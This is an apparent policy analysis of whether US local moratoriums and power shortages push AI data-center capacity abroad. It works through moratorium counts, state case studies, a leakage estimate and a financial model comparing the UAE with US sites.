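# Domestic opposition to data centers, the move of AI compute abroad, and its effect on security and oversight

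## The claim that opposition at home moves AI compute abroad

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, the largest of which need about as much electricity as a city. Most of the world's AI computing power, or compute, is in the United States, where many communities do not want new data centers nearby. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) charts 173 new moratoriums (temporary bans on approving or building data centers) in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Many places are also short of electricity. Some therefore warn that companies that cannot build at home will build abroad, partly in countries whose governments oversee advanced AI less closely, where thieves could steal it more easily and regulators would have less control over it.

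Versions of this warning come from left and right. Jesse Marks's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, written for the Arab Gulf States Institute in September 2026, argues that resistance in the United States is pushing Silicon Valley to explore offshoring some of its compute, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are bidding for it. Barnes's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, points to Latin America as "a more pliant environment". *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*, a conservative opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, predicts that a moratorium would send investment elsewhere and leave the country dependent on foreign-controlled technology. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) warns of a threat to American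 leadership.

On November 20, 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Trump had not yet told his officials about the tax, and Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found no such policy in that day's White House releases.

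Trump and the Atlantic Council are worried about America's lead, while others are worried about oversight. These concerns are separate, because a data center in Abu Dhabi could belong to an American company and add to that lead, yet still be easier to steal from or harder to inspect than the same building in Texas.

### What an AI data center holds

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opened a research series on this subject in August 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the contents of an advanced site. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to make it.

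Training produces a model's weights. For weeks or months, chips run the model over a huge body of data and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its outputs. No customer is waiting for an answer, so the site can be far from the model's eventual users. Inference means running the finished model. Users are often waiting for the output, and Brookings notes that a site near them improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs, which is one reason American companies already run so much AI abroad.

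The line between training and inference is not sharp. Developers also use inference for their own research, and Brookings groups that work with training as part of developing frontier models (those at or near the most capable of their time). Chips also cannot run a model unless its weights are on site, so a foreign data center used only to answer users' questions still holds a copy of the model it serves.

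It is also unclear whether new data centers will be used mainly for training or inference. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. It also cites a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI, which found the trend unclear because higher demand may lead developers to train even larger models.

To open any of these sites, a developer needs chips, power and permits, and having more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, warns that chips without electricity can end up in a warehouse. Chips and servers make up the large majority of the capital cost, but they cost about the same everywhere. Power and permits differ from place to place, so they have an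 outsized influence on where companies build. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", whatever the electricity costs.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

Spelled out, the warning is a chain:

1. Local opposition or scarce power delays a project in the United States, or stops it.
2. The developer builds the capacity abroad instead.
3. The host state, the country on whose territory the data center now stands, oversees it less well than the United States would have.
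4. Security suffers, or it becomes harder to verify that countries keep to an agreement on AI.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and much of the public argument jumps from the delay straight to the harm.

Community opposition that blocks municipal permits has become a bottleneck, according to *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). But the same report says technology companies are offering host communities more money and less secrecy, and some communities will presumably accept. Where the grid is the obstacle, developers can generate electricity on site (behind-the-meter power), and Brookings finds that they are doing so faster in the United States than in most other major economies. Davis and Olson concluded in October 2026 that the buildout "surges on" despite the pushback. Their conclusion comes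 closest to directly rebutting the warning that compute will move abroad, though the national total can rise even while many projects are stalled.

A stalled project can wait, shrink, or move a few miles rather than leave the country. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, uses the case to argue for a national halt. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) opposes a national halt but also says that firms refused by one county can build in another that wants them, "whereas a federal ban would likely push those investments overseas."

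I think both are right to separate the two kinds of restriction.

Developers blocked by a county moratorium can still look elsewhere in the country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a nationwide moratorium bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), it would halt construction and upgrades at data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more until national safeguards are in place. How developers respond to a county's refusal is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to such a law.

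Building data centers abroad also involves delays. Tsui (2026) reported in *Developers are rethinking data center design* that the backlash has reached Asia. If speed matters more to developers than cheap electricity, as the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies, a foreign site is attractive mainly when it would open sooner than a domestic one.

A list of foreign projects does not establish that domestic opposition moved any of them, because American companies also build abroad for other reasons, including foreign customers, cheap energy and Gulf investors' money. Trump announced the agreements for large AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, a year before the spike in moratoriums, so that spike cannot explain them. Marks cites Brookings to support the idea that constraints at home could push a meaningful share of capacity overseas, but Brookings leaves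 open whether they will, and adds that the United States still has one of the world's fastest times to power (the time from project approval to the first running chips).

Host countries differ widely. Trump's one example was a company that wants to build in Finland, a democracy in the European Union and NATO. If blocked American projects went mostly to Finland, the United States might lose jobs and tax revenue, but there would be little support for the argument about weak oversight. Even in a country with few rules on AI, oversight would be weaker than at home only where the United States has stricter rules and enforces them.

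The harm, if any, from moving compute abroad depends on what the chips are used for. This is Brookings' central point, and it asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. (The project is supported by Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world.) The risks Brookings considers, including theft, sabotage and political leverage for the host country, are greatest at sites that develop frontier models. They are much lower at a site that runs an older model for local shoppers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so blocking a data center does not necessarily remove a site for frontier training. Epoch adds that the top developers' share may become much larger within a few years.

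### Leakage, and how to size the effect

Climate economists study a similar problem. When one country taxes or caps carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that do not, raising emissions there. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that the policy causes, divided by the cut at home. If emissions fall by 100 tons at home and rise by 20 tons abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 20 percent.

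For compute, the leakage rate is the share of the capacity blocked in one country that companies build in another country as a result. This gives a simple accounting identity:

**compute in weakly overseen hosts because of opposition = capacity blocked × leakage rate × share going to such hosts**

To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose opposition blocks 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centers in the United States. If leakage is 10 percent, companies build 1 GW abroad that they would otherwise have built at home. If half of that goes to hosts with weak oversight, those hosts gain 10 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.5 GW. The other 0.5 GW goes to well-governed hosts, and companies build the remaining 9 GW elsewhere in the United States or not at all.

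Because the terms are multiplied, a small value for any one keeps the product small. The same example gives 2.5 GW with 50 percent leakage. It gives 0.1 GW if leakage stays at 10 percent but only a tenth of the displaced capacity goes to weak hosts.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 advanced chips, with a little over 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The invented result of half a gigawatt is roughly two and a half times that. It could matter a great deal on one campus, but if it were split among five countries at 100 megawatts each, every site would be of a size that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. The identity gives the amount of compute that moves but doesn't measure how dangerous that compute is.

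Blocked capacity should include only projects that would have gone ahead without the opposition, not those that would have failed anyway for lack of money or customers. A project that opens at home a year late loses one year of computing, so counting it as a permanent loss would inflate the total.

Leakage can also happen less visibly, through the market. In the climate case, a country that burns less oil lowers the world price, and other countries then burn more. Something similar could happen with chips because, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), demand for them still exceeds supply. If an American site cannot take its delivery, the chips may go to another buyer, possibly a foreign one, even though the original developer does not move. How often this would happen depends on how many other American sites are ready to take the chips and which foreign buyers the US government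 allows to have them.

### Where the compute is

Any move of AI compute abroad would start from a very uneven distribution. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance in large chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5 percent.

In October 2026 the group published a newer estimate of national shares using a different method, based mainly on customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share was 78 percent for the first half of 2026 alone, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the release.

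The 75 percent figure describes known clusters at one moment, while the newer 72 percent figure adds up several years of chip deliveries, so the difference between them does not show a decline. The cluster data covers China especially poorly, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in it as lower bounds. Lists of famous sites are also incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the top 60, but all the sites on Epoch's list, including some still under construction, amount to only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute.

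AI compute can also be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by customers in a third. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the three-quarters figure, notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent chips over a network from almost anywhere.

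The 78 percent figure comes too early to settle much about whether opposition at home moves compute abroad. It seems to count against the claim, because the American share of new compute was above its average since 2022 while moratoriums multiplied. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, so many of the chips that arrived in early 2026 went into projects approved well before the wave of moratoriums. A data center that a county rejected in June 2026 might otherwise have opened around the middle of 2028, and its absence would not begin to show in the national shares until then.

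## How local opposition and power shortages delay US data centers

The developer of a large US data center needs decisions from several public bodies, and usually from a power company, before the data center can run. Any of them can delay the project.

### Who can stop a project

Developers usually need local approval first. A city council, county commission or town board controls zoning (what owners may build where) and generally must vote for a change before a data center can go on farmland. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists other local powers, including setback rules, bans and moratoriums. Groton, Connecticut, for example, bans data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. Voters sometimes decide directly. They had decided 47 local measures on data centers by November 4, 2026, and favored tighter controls in 46, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia cited in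 Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

State law limits what localities can do. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to pause applications because they doubted they had the legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). West Virginia forbids counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

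State agencies issue most environmental permits, including the air permits needed for on-site gas turbines. A governor can therefore halt new projects across a whole state without passing a law by telling the agency to stop issuing permits. The governors of New York and Texas both did so in 2026.

The utility or regional grid operator studies whether the network can carry a data center's load and decides when to connect it. A state commission regulates the utility's rates, and in some states energy commissions also control where large users may connect. Rates seldom stop a particular project, but they are a major reason residents turn against data centers. According to the independent monitor of PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid, demand from data centers accounted for 70 percent of a year's rise in electricity prices there, or $9.3 billion (cited in Tran 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*).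 Some analysts partly blame PJM's repeated misjudgments of future demand. In Georgia, Democrats campaigning on utility bills won two seats on the rate-setting commission in 2025 by more than 25 points.

Residents can also sue, typically arguing that the local government did not follow its own permitting procedures. Federal agencies play a smaller role, but an interstate gas pipeline needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and this requirement mattered a great deal in New Mexico.

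### What the counts measure

The best-documented count of moratoriums is *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), by Michael Bommarito, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's center for legal informatics. He used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, minutes and news articles from all 50 states. The April 2026 edition lists 222 measures, of which 148 were in force and 24 were only pending or proposed. The 222 measures include moratoriums on solar, wind, batteries and cryptocurrency mining, not only data centers. Most of the moratoriums last 6 to 12 months. The 173 new moratoriums that Davis and Olson charted for June 2026 come from a later update of the same survey.

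Other trackers get quite different totals. The newsletter Interconnected counted 183 active moratoriums in August 2026, barely more than Bommarito's figure for new ones in June alone. Davis and Olson put the number at more than 300 in late October, but three weeks earlier Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) had reported pauses in almost 500 towns, cities and counties. Some of the gap comes from whether trackers include permanent bans and expired pauses. All of the trackers show a steep rise in 2026. Moratorium proposals rarely fail once they reach a vote, according to a National League of Cities tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

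Counts of stalled projects come mainly from Data Center Watch, run by the consulting firm 10a Labs, which follows activist groups, local officials and social media and advises clients on political risk. Data Center Watch counts projects that developers have delayed or abandoned amid local resistance. Tran gives its figures for the second quarter of 2025, when the 20 projects were in 11 states and made up two-thirds of those it was tracking. Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give figures for the first two quarters of 2026.

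| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | over $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The number of stalled projects fell by two-fifths in a quarter whose last month saw 173 new moratoriums. If moratoriums were mostly stopping live projects, both numbers would probably rise together.

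Many places that tried to restrict data centers had few or no projects to stop. When Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November 2026, the city said it had no applications for any. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and no plans past an early stage. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site through permit filings and satellite images. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban in April.

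Even where there is a project, "blocked or delayed" overstates the lost capacity because it counts a three-month delay the same as a cancellation. It also includes projects that might never have gone ahead. Announcing a data center costs little, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found that nearly all the projects stopped by opposition had neither ordered equipment nor secured an agreement to connect to the grid. A developer that loses one site may build on another. Opposition is also seldom the sole cause. Data Center Watch itself warned, in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies, since utilities, infrastructure and the market also play a part.

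In September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the rest either already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired. By mid-October the estimate was 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That estimate excludes the statewide freeze in Texas.

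SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, and Data Center Watch sells warnings about political risk, so both have a commercial interest in their side of the argument. The SemiAnalysis number is the better estimate of the blocked capacity in the leakage identity. It is still too high, because the 2.3 GW will probably come online late rather than be blocked.

### New York, Texas and New Mexico

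New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill on June 4, 2026. The bill would pause projects above 20 megawatts for a year, pending an environmental review, according to CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for larger facilities by executive order. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW. That is a lot for three or four projects, but New York was never a main location for AI data centers, and other states were slow to copy it. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant in August even as cities and counties went ahead.

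Texas matters much more because it is the largest American market. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect to the state's grid. The audit began on August 3 and added months of delay. On September 21 Abbott also had the state's environmental regulator stop approving permits for data centers. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of efforts to slow the industry before the election. The pause also affected developers who had planned to avoid the grid by burning gas on site, because they still needed the regulator's permits.

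The freeze was incomplete. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that two nonprofits, FracTracker and Public Citizen, had identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Abbott then lost the election, and Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, reported that the regulator was reviewing permits again by November 17. The freeze had lasted about eight weeks. For the separate grid audit, the grid operator, ERCOT, was aiming to file its report on December 10.

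Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how a funded project can be delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the delay from official filings. The campus was to generate its own electricity with two separate sets of gas turbines. Under federal air rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a much stricter review. The caps proposed in the permit applications were 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In December 2025, the state's environment department found that the turbines could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that caps so close to the threshold were unenforceable.

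The public submitted about 7,155 comments. In March 2026 the department postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, all of which had to arrive through one new pipeline. The State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May FERC opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, but in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

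Opposition from residents and environmental groups slowed each step, but the developer also chose an aggressive permitting strategy and depended on an unbuilt pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size, though it can add enough months that the project misses strict deadlines.

### Why 2027 looks safe and 2028 does not

Davis and Olson base their case that the buildout is not stopping largely on a SemiAnalysis forecast of more than 50 GW of new capacity in 2027. They present this as a US figure, but SemiAnalysis gives it as a world total, both in *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), where the forecast first appeared, and in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). The US share is still very large. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW in the top 20 states alone and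 find that about three-quarters of it is already under construction. Local moratoriums are likely to delay 2.3 GW, or about 7 percent of the 33.8 GW.

The investor Brad Gerstner doubts the forecast, but his guess that only about 25 GW would get built worldwide in 2027 was a hunch and looks too low. In reply, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point to satellite pictures of 40 campuses, together more than 24 GW, that are in advanced construction and due that year. These campuses are a small fraction of the sites they track.

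The projects most exposed to the 2026 backlash are those due in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 GW of net additions in the United States that year, and developers have not started most of it. Close to 30 percent is in Texas. Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues calculated that if a candidate favoring a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would be 5.7 GW. Many of these projects would already have their permits or could wait out a pause, so the figures measure exposure and are not estimates of lost capacity.

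The 2026 midterm elections went badly for the industry. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 35 percent of the 34 winning governors it had tallied support bans or moratoriums, and another 59 percent support regulation or conditions. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) thought the Democratic governors' wins would probably slow development. Within a week of the elections, Boise adopted its moratorium and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended one to June 2027.

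Texas is again the biggest unknown. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature passes a law that gives communities a say, protects households from higher bills and ends tax breaks for data centers. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and a new law might not take effect until late summer. A pause from Hinojosa's first weeks in office until then would last seven or eight months, several times longer than Abbott's. But the permits that the regulator issues before the pause starts will reduce the number of projects it could affect, and Hinojosa may settle for less than a full moratorium.

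### Where power and equipment are the obstacle

Many delayed projects are waiting for electricity or the equipment that delivers it, and have no organized opponents. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's view that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers.

The grid is the tightest constraint in crowded metropolitan areas. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a new connection now takes seven to ten years in several of them. Elsewhere, queues can overstate demand. In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW, nearly five times Texas's record demand, and over 87 percent of it was for data centers. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the data center demand in that queue to be phantom. Speculative filings slowed after a Texas law required applicants to prove control of a site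 and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

Electrical equipment is scarce everywhere. Most critical items take more than a year to arrive, one transformer component takes three to five years, and several large manufacturers have sold out of their main products for the next three or four years. Buyers with cash pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, so the shortage hurts small and new developers most.

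In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that these problems could together delay as many as half of the data centers due worldwide that year, a warning that was widely repeated. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the warning was based on up to 11 GW that showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that Sightline mostly tracked publicly announced megaprojects, which are the most likely to be delayed, and that it counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States when the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. Their own forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis has the better evidence on this point because it checked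 individual sites.

Local votes hinder data centers mostly in and around cities. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that bans were concentrated in metro areas, while more of the new facilities were going to rural areas. In New York and Oregon, the obstacle is state approvals. In October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

The cause of a delay affects whether a project might move abroad. Building in another country lets a developer avoid local opposition or a congested American grid. It helps less with a shortage of transformers, because the same manufacturers supply the rest of the world. It also helps less with a shortage of chips, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think could replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

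### Ways around the obstacles inside the country

Large developers hold land in several locations at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that these developers increasingly withdraw before a vote they are likely to lose, so that opponents elsewhere have no public rejection to cite, and then move to another jurisdiction or file a changed design. They have many places to go, since thirty-eight states offer data centers some kind of tax incentive. Developers prefer to make these moves quietly, and nobody seems to have counted them. Hundreds of local moratoriums have hardly changed the national forecast, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that the moves work. Statewide freezes are harder to get around, particularly in a state as large as Texas.

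One leading developer after another is bypassing the grid and burning gas on site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. This can save years where the connection queue is long, but the turbines need gas and air permits, and neighbors object to the fumes. Project Jupiter ran into all of these problems, and Abbott's September order blocked the same approach in Texas. Some companies pay to expand the grid instead. Meta, for example, is covering the full cost of a dedicated power plant that the utility Entergy will run.

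President Trump's Executive Order 14318 told agencies to speed up permits for data centers, including on federal land, where counties have less say. It is unclear how much time this has saved. A site on federal land still needs power lines or a gas supply, and a federal agency, FERC, opened the longest review of Project Jupiter.

**Overriding states and localities.** The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws on AI, but its December 2025 order proposed leaving state rules on data centers alone. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that a separate part of the order directs agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and makes no exception for data center rules. A broader federal override looks unlikely for now, with Democrats in control of both chambers of Congress. States can override their own towns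 more easily. West Virginia has done so, and other states have set deadlines for local decisions or narrowed the grounds for refusal. These laws remove a local veto, but residents can still sue or vote out the legislators who passed them.

**Bargaining with residents.** Under its Community-First AI Infrastructure plan, Microsoft has promised to stop accepting local tax breaks, pay for energy upgrades and use less water. Seven companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, also signed a nonbinding compact with the White House to pay all the costs of the new power plants and transmission lines their data centers need. These promises came before the moratoriums of June 2026, so they did not calm the opposition, though it might have been stronger without them. In a poll that month, only 27 percent of voters said they would support an AI data center in their community, the lowest share for any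 project listed, including a nuclear plant, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Developers are more likely to reach a deal with officials who want conditions rather than a halt. Among the 20 nominees for governor that Barkin and colleagues examined, 11 wanted conditions, such as studies of water use, payment for new infrastructure and an end to secrecy agreements. Developers can pay to meet most of these conditions, and Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements. The other nine wanted a pause on new construction, which developers cannot avoid by paying for grid upgrades.

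## When a delayed project is worth moving abroad

A developer that cannot bargain its way past a local refusal can wait, build elsewhere in the country, or build abroad. Companies usually compare such options by discounting cash flows. They forecast what each site would earn and cost in every year of its life, and count later amounts for less, because money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 6 percent, $100 due in a year is worth about $94 now. Adding up the discounted amounts gives the value of the site:

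**value = sum over all years t of (revenue − costs − taxes in year t) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t**

Building abroad makes sense if

**value abroad − value at home after the delay > cost and risk of moving**

The right-hand side covers everything that isn't in the site's own accounts: the difficulty of getting export licenses for the chips, the risk that the host government turns hostile, and any punishment at home, such as the tax Trump threatened. It varies by company and is very hard to estimate, more so than the two values on the left.

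### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for this purpose and published the results in June 2026. They placed the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its owner is a hyperscaler that pays for it out of its own profits and replaces its Nvidia GB200 chips after four years.

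The model sets revenue at what the chips would earn on the rental market. The rental price starts at $10 an hour per chip, with the chips busy 70 percent of the time, and falls as better chips appear. The model counts twelve years of cash flows, then adds eight times average annual earnings (before interest, taxes and depreciation) for the site's remaining life. The discount rate is about 6 percent above inflation. For power, the model averages two cases. In one, the developer burns gas on site until the grid connection arrives, and in the other it waits for the connection before opening.

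On these assumptions, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Loses state tax incentives | $338 million |
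| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers | $172 million |

Electricity costs less than 5 percent of the site's revenue, so a developer should be willing to pay double the American power price if that gets the site open a year sooner.

When a site is delayed, its owner mostly loses the return on the money in the meantime, because the site still earns its revenue eventually and the owner also buys the chips later. For a site that takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, that loss is much smaller than the over $2 billion in revenue that a year's delay would postpone. At a 6 percent discount rate, pushing every cash flow back by a year takes $566 million off $10 billion, close to the model's $543 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. For a company that needs a 10 percent return, a year's delay would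 take about 9 percent off the value of the site.

The losses in the table do not rise smoothly with the length of the delay, because the model discounts by whole years. A delay that pushes the chip purchase into the next year produces an artificial saving, so two six-month delays would cost $706 million, but a single one-year delay costs $543 million. Differences of about $100 million between delays don't mean much.

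A delay probably costs a company racing to build the best model more than the table shows, because the rental price of a chip doesn't include the advantage of having compute sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with more compute today can train stronger models, win more customers and use those models to help build the next generation.

### How large the UAE's lead is

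The UAE ranks first of the ten countries and the United States second. A site in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent, or about $350 million, more than one in the United States. A six-month delay in the United States costs the same amount, so it doubles the UAE's advantage to about $700 million.

The UAE is $350 million ahead even when the American project is on time, yet American companies still build mostly at home. For most projects, either the cost and risk of moving exceed that amount, or something else prevents the move, such as a shortage of ready sites in the UAE. If the cost and risk are equivalent to $500 million, a three-month delay at home is enough to justify moving, but if they are equivalent to $1 billion, even a one-year delay is not enough.

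*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same to build and run in the UAE as in the United States. This suggests that the lead does not come from cheap construction or cheap power. The United States has cheaper energy, a more suitable natural environment and a more experienced industry, but construction costs more there and permits take longer. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE.

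The two findings are compatible. GovAI compared costs but left out how long a very large site waits for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues included time, but the difference in timelines explains only part of the UAE's lead. They estimate that getting power takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, and two months are worth little more than $100 million. Since the UAE has no advantage in power or climate, most of the rest probably comes from taxes.

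GovAI suggests that hyperscalers may be interested in the UAE, even if costs are similar, because of subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, business that an investment there may open up, and a wish to hedge against delays in the United States. The warning that opposition pushes compute abroad depends on this last motive, but GovAI offers it only as one possibility and does not measure it.

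With one more year of delay, the United States falls from second place to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE and three democracies (Finland, India and Canada). Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want a coalition of democracies to share the buildout, did not include Saudi Arabia or any other Gulf state besides the UAE, so the ranking does not cover every country bidding for American projects. It still suggests that a developer who gives up on the United States has good alternatives outside the Gulf.

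### The effect of the war with Iran

The 3.5 percent lead does not account for the 2026 war, in which Iranian drones struck data centers in the Gulf, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two illustrative war scenarios. In the short war, construction in the UAE takes six months longer, costs other than chips and servers rise by 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. The UAE site is then worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In the prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, the same costs rise by 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent of capital spending a year. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

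These results, combined with the cost of American delays, show how long a delay would have to last before the UAE site was worth more than the American one. The table gives the UAE site's advantage in millions of dollars, excluding any cost of moving. A minus sign means the American site is still worth more.

| Delay in the United States | UAE at peace | Short war | Prolonged war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
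| None | +350 | −170 | −780 |
| 3 months | +530 | +10 | −600 |
| 6 months | +700 | +180 | −430 |
| 1 year | +890 | +370 | −240 |
| 18 months | +1,230 | +710 | +100 |

A US project would have to be delayed by three months for the UAE to be an equally good choice after a short war, and by about 16 months after a prolonged one. Most local moratoriums last 6 to 12 months, so after a prolonged war a developer would do better to wait one out than to move to the UAE, even if moving cost nothing.

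The insurance figures may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that, after the fighting broke out, war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured, five to ten times the rates in their scenarios. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project near Abu Dhabi, cost $7.6 billion. Full cover for half of that at the wartime rate would cost $190 million a year, and two years of premiums would more than erase the UAE's peacetime lead. Rates may fall again, and a rich company may choose to insure only part of a site.

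So far, construction has held up better than either scenario implies. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. In November 2025, before the war, Epoch AI had expected them to be running by December 2026. The finished buildings may still lack some of their chips, but the first phase is clearly not six months behind. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) had argued that treating the strikes as the end of the Gulf's ambitions was a mistake. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also describes projects going ahead.

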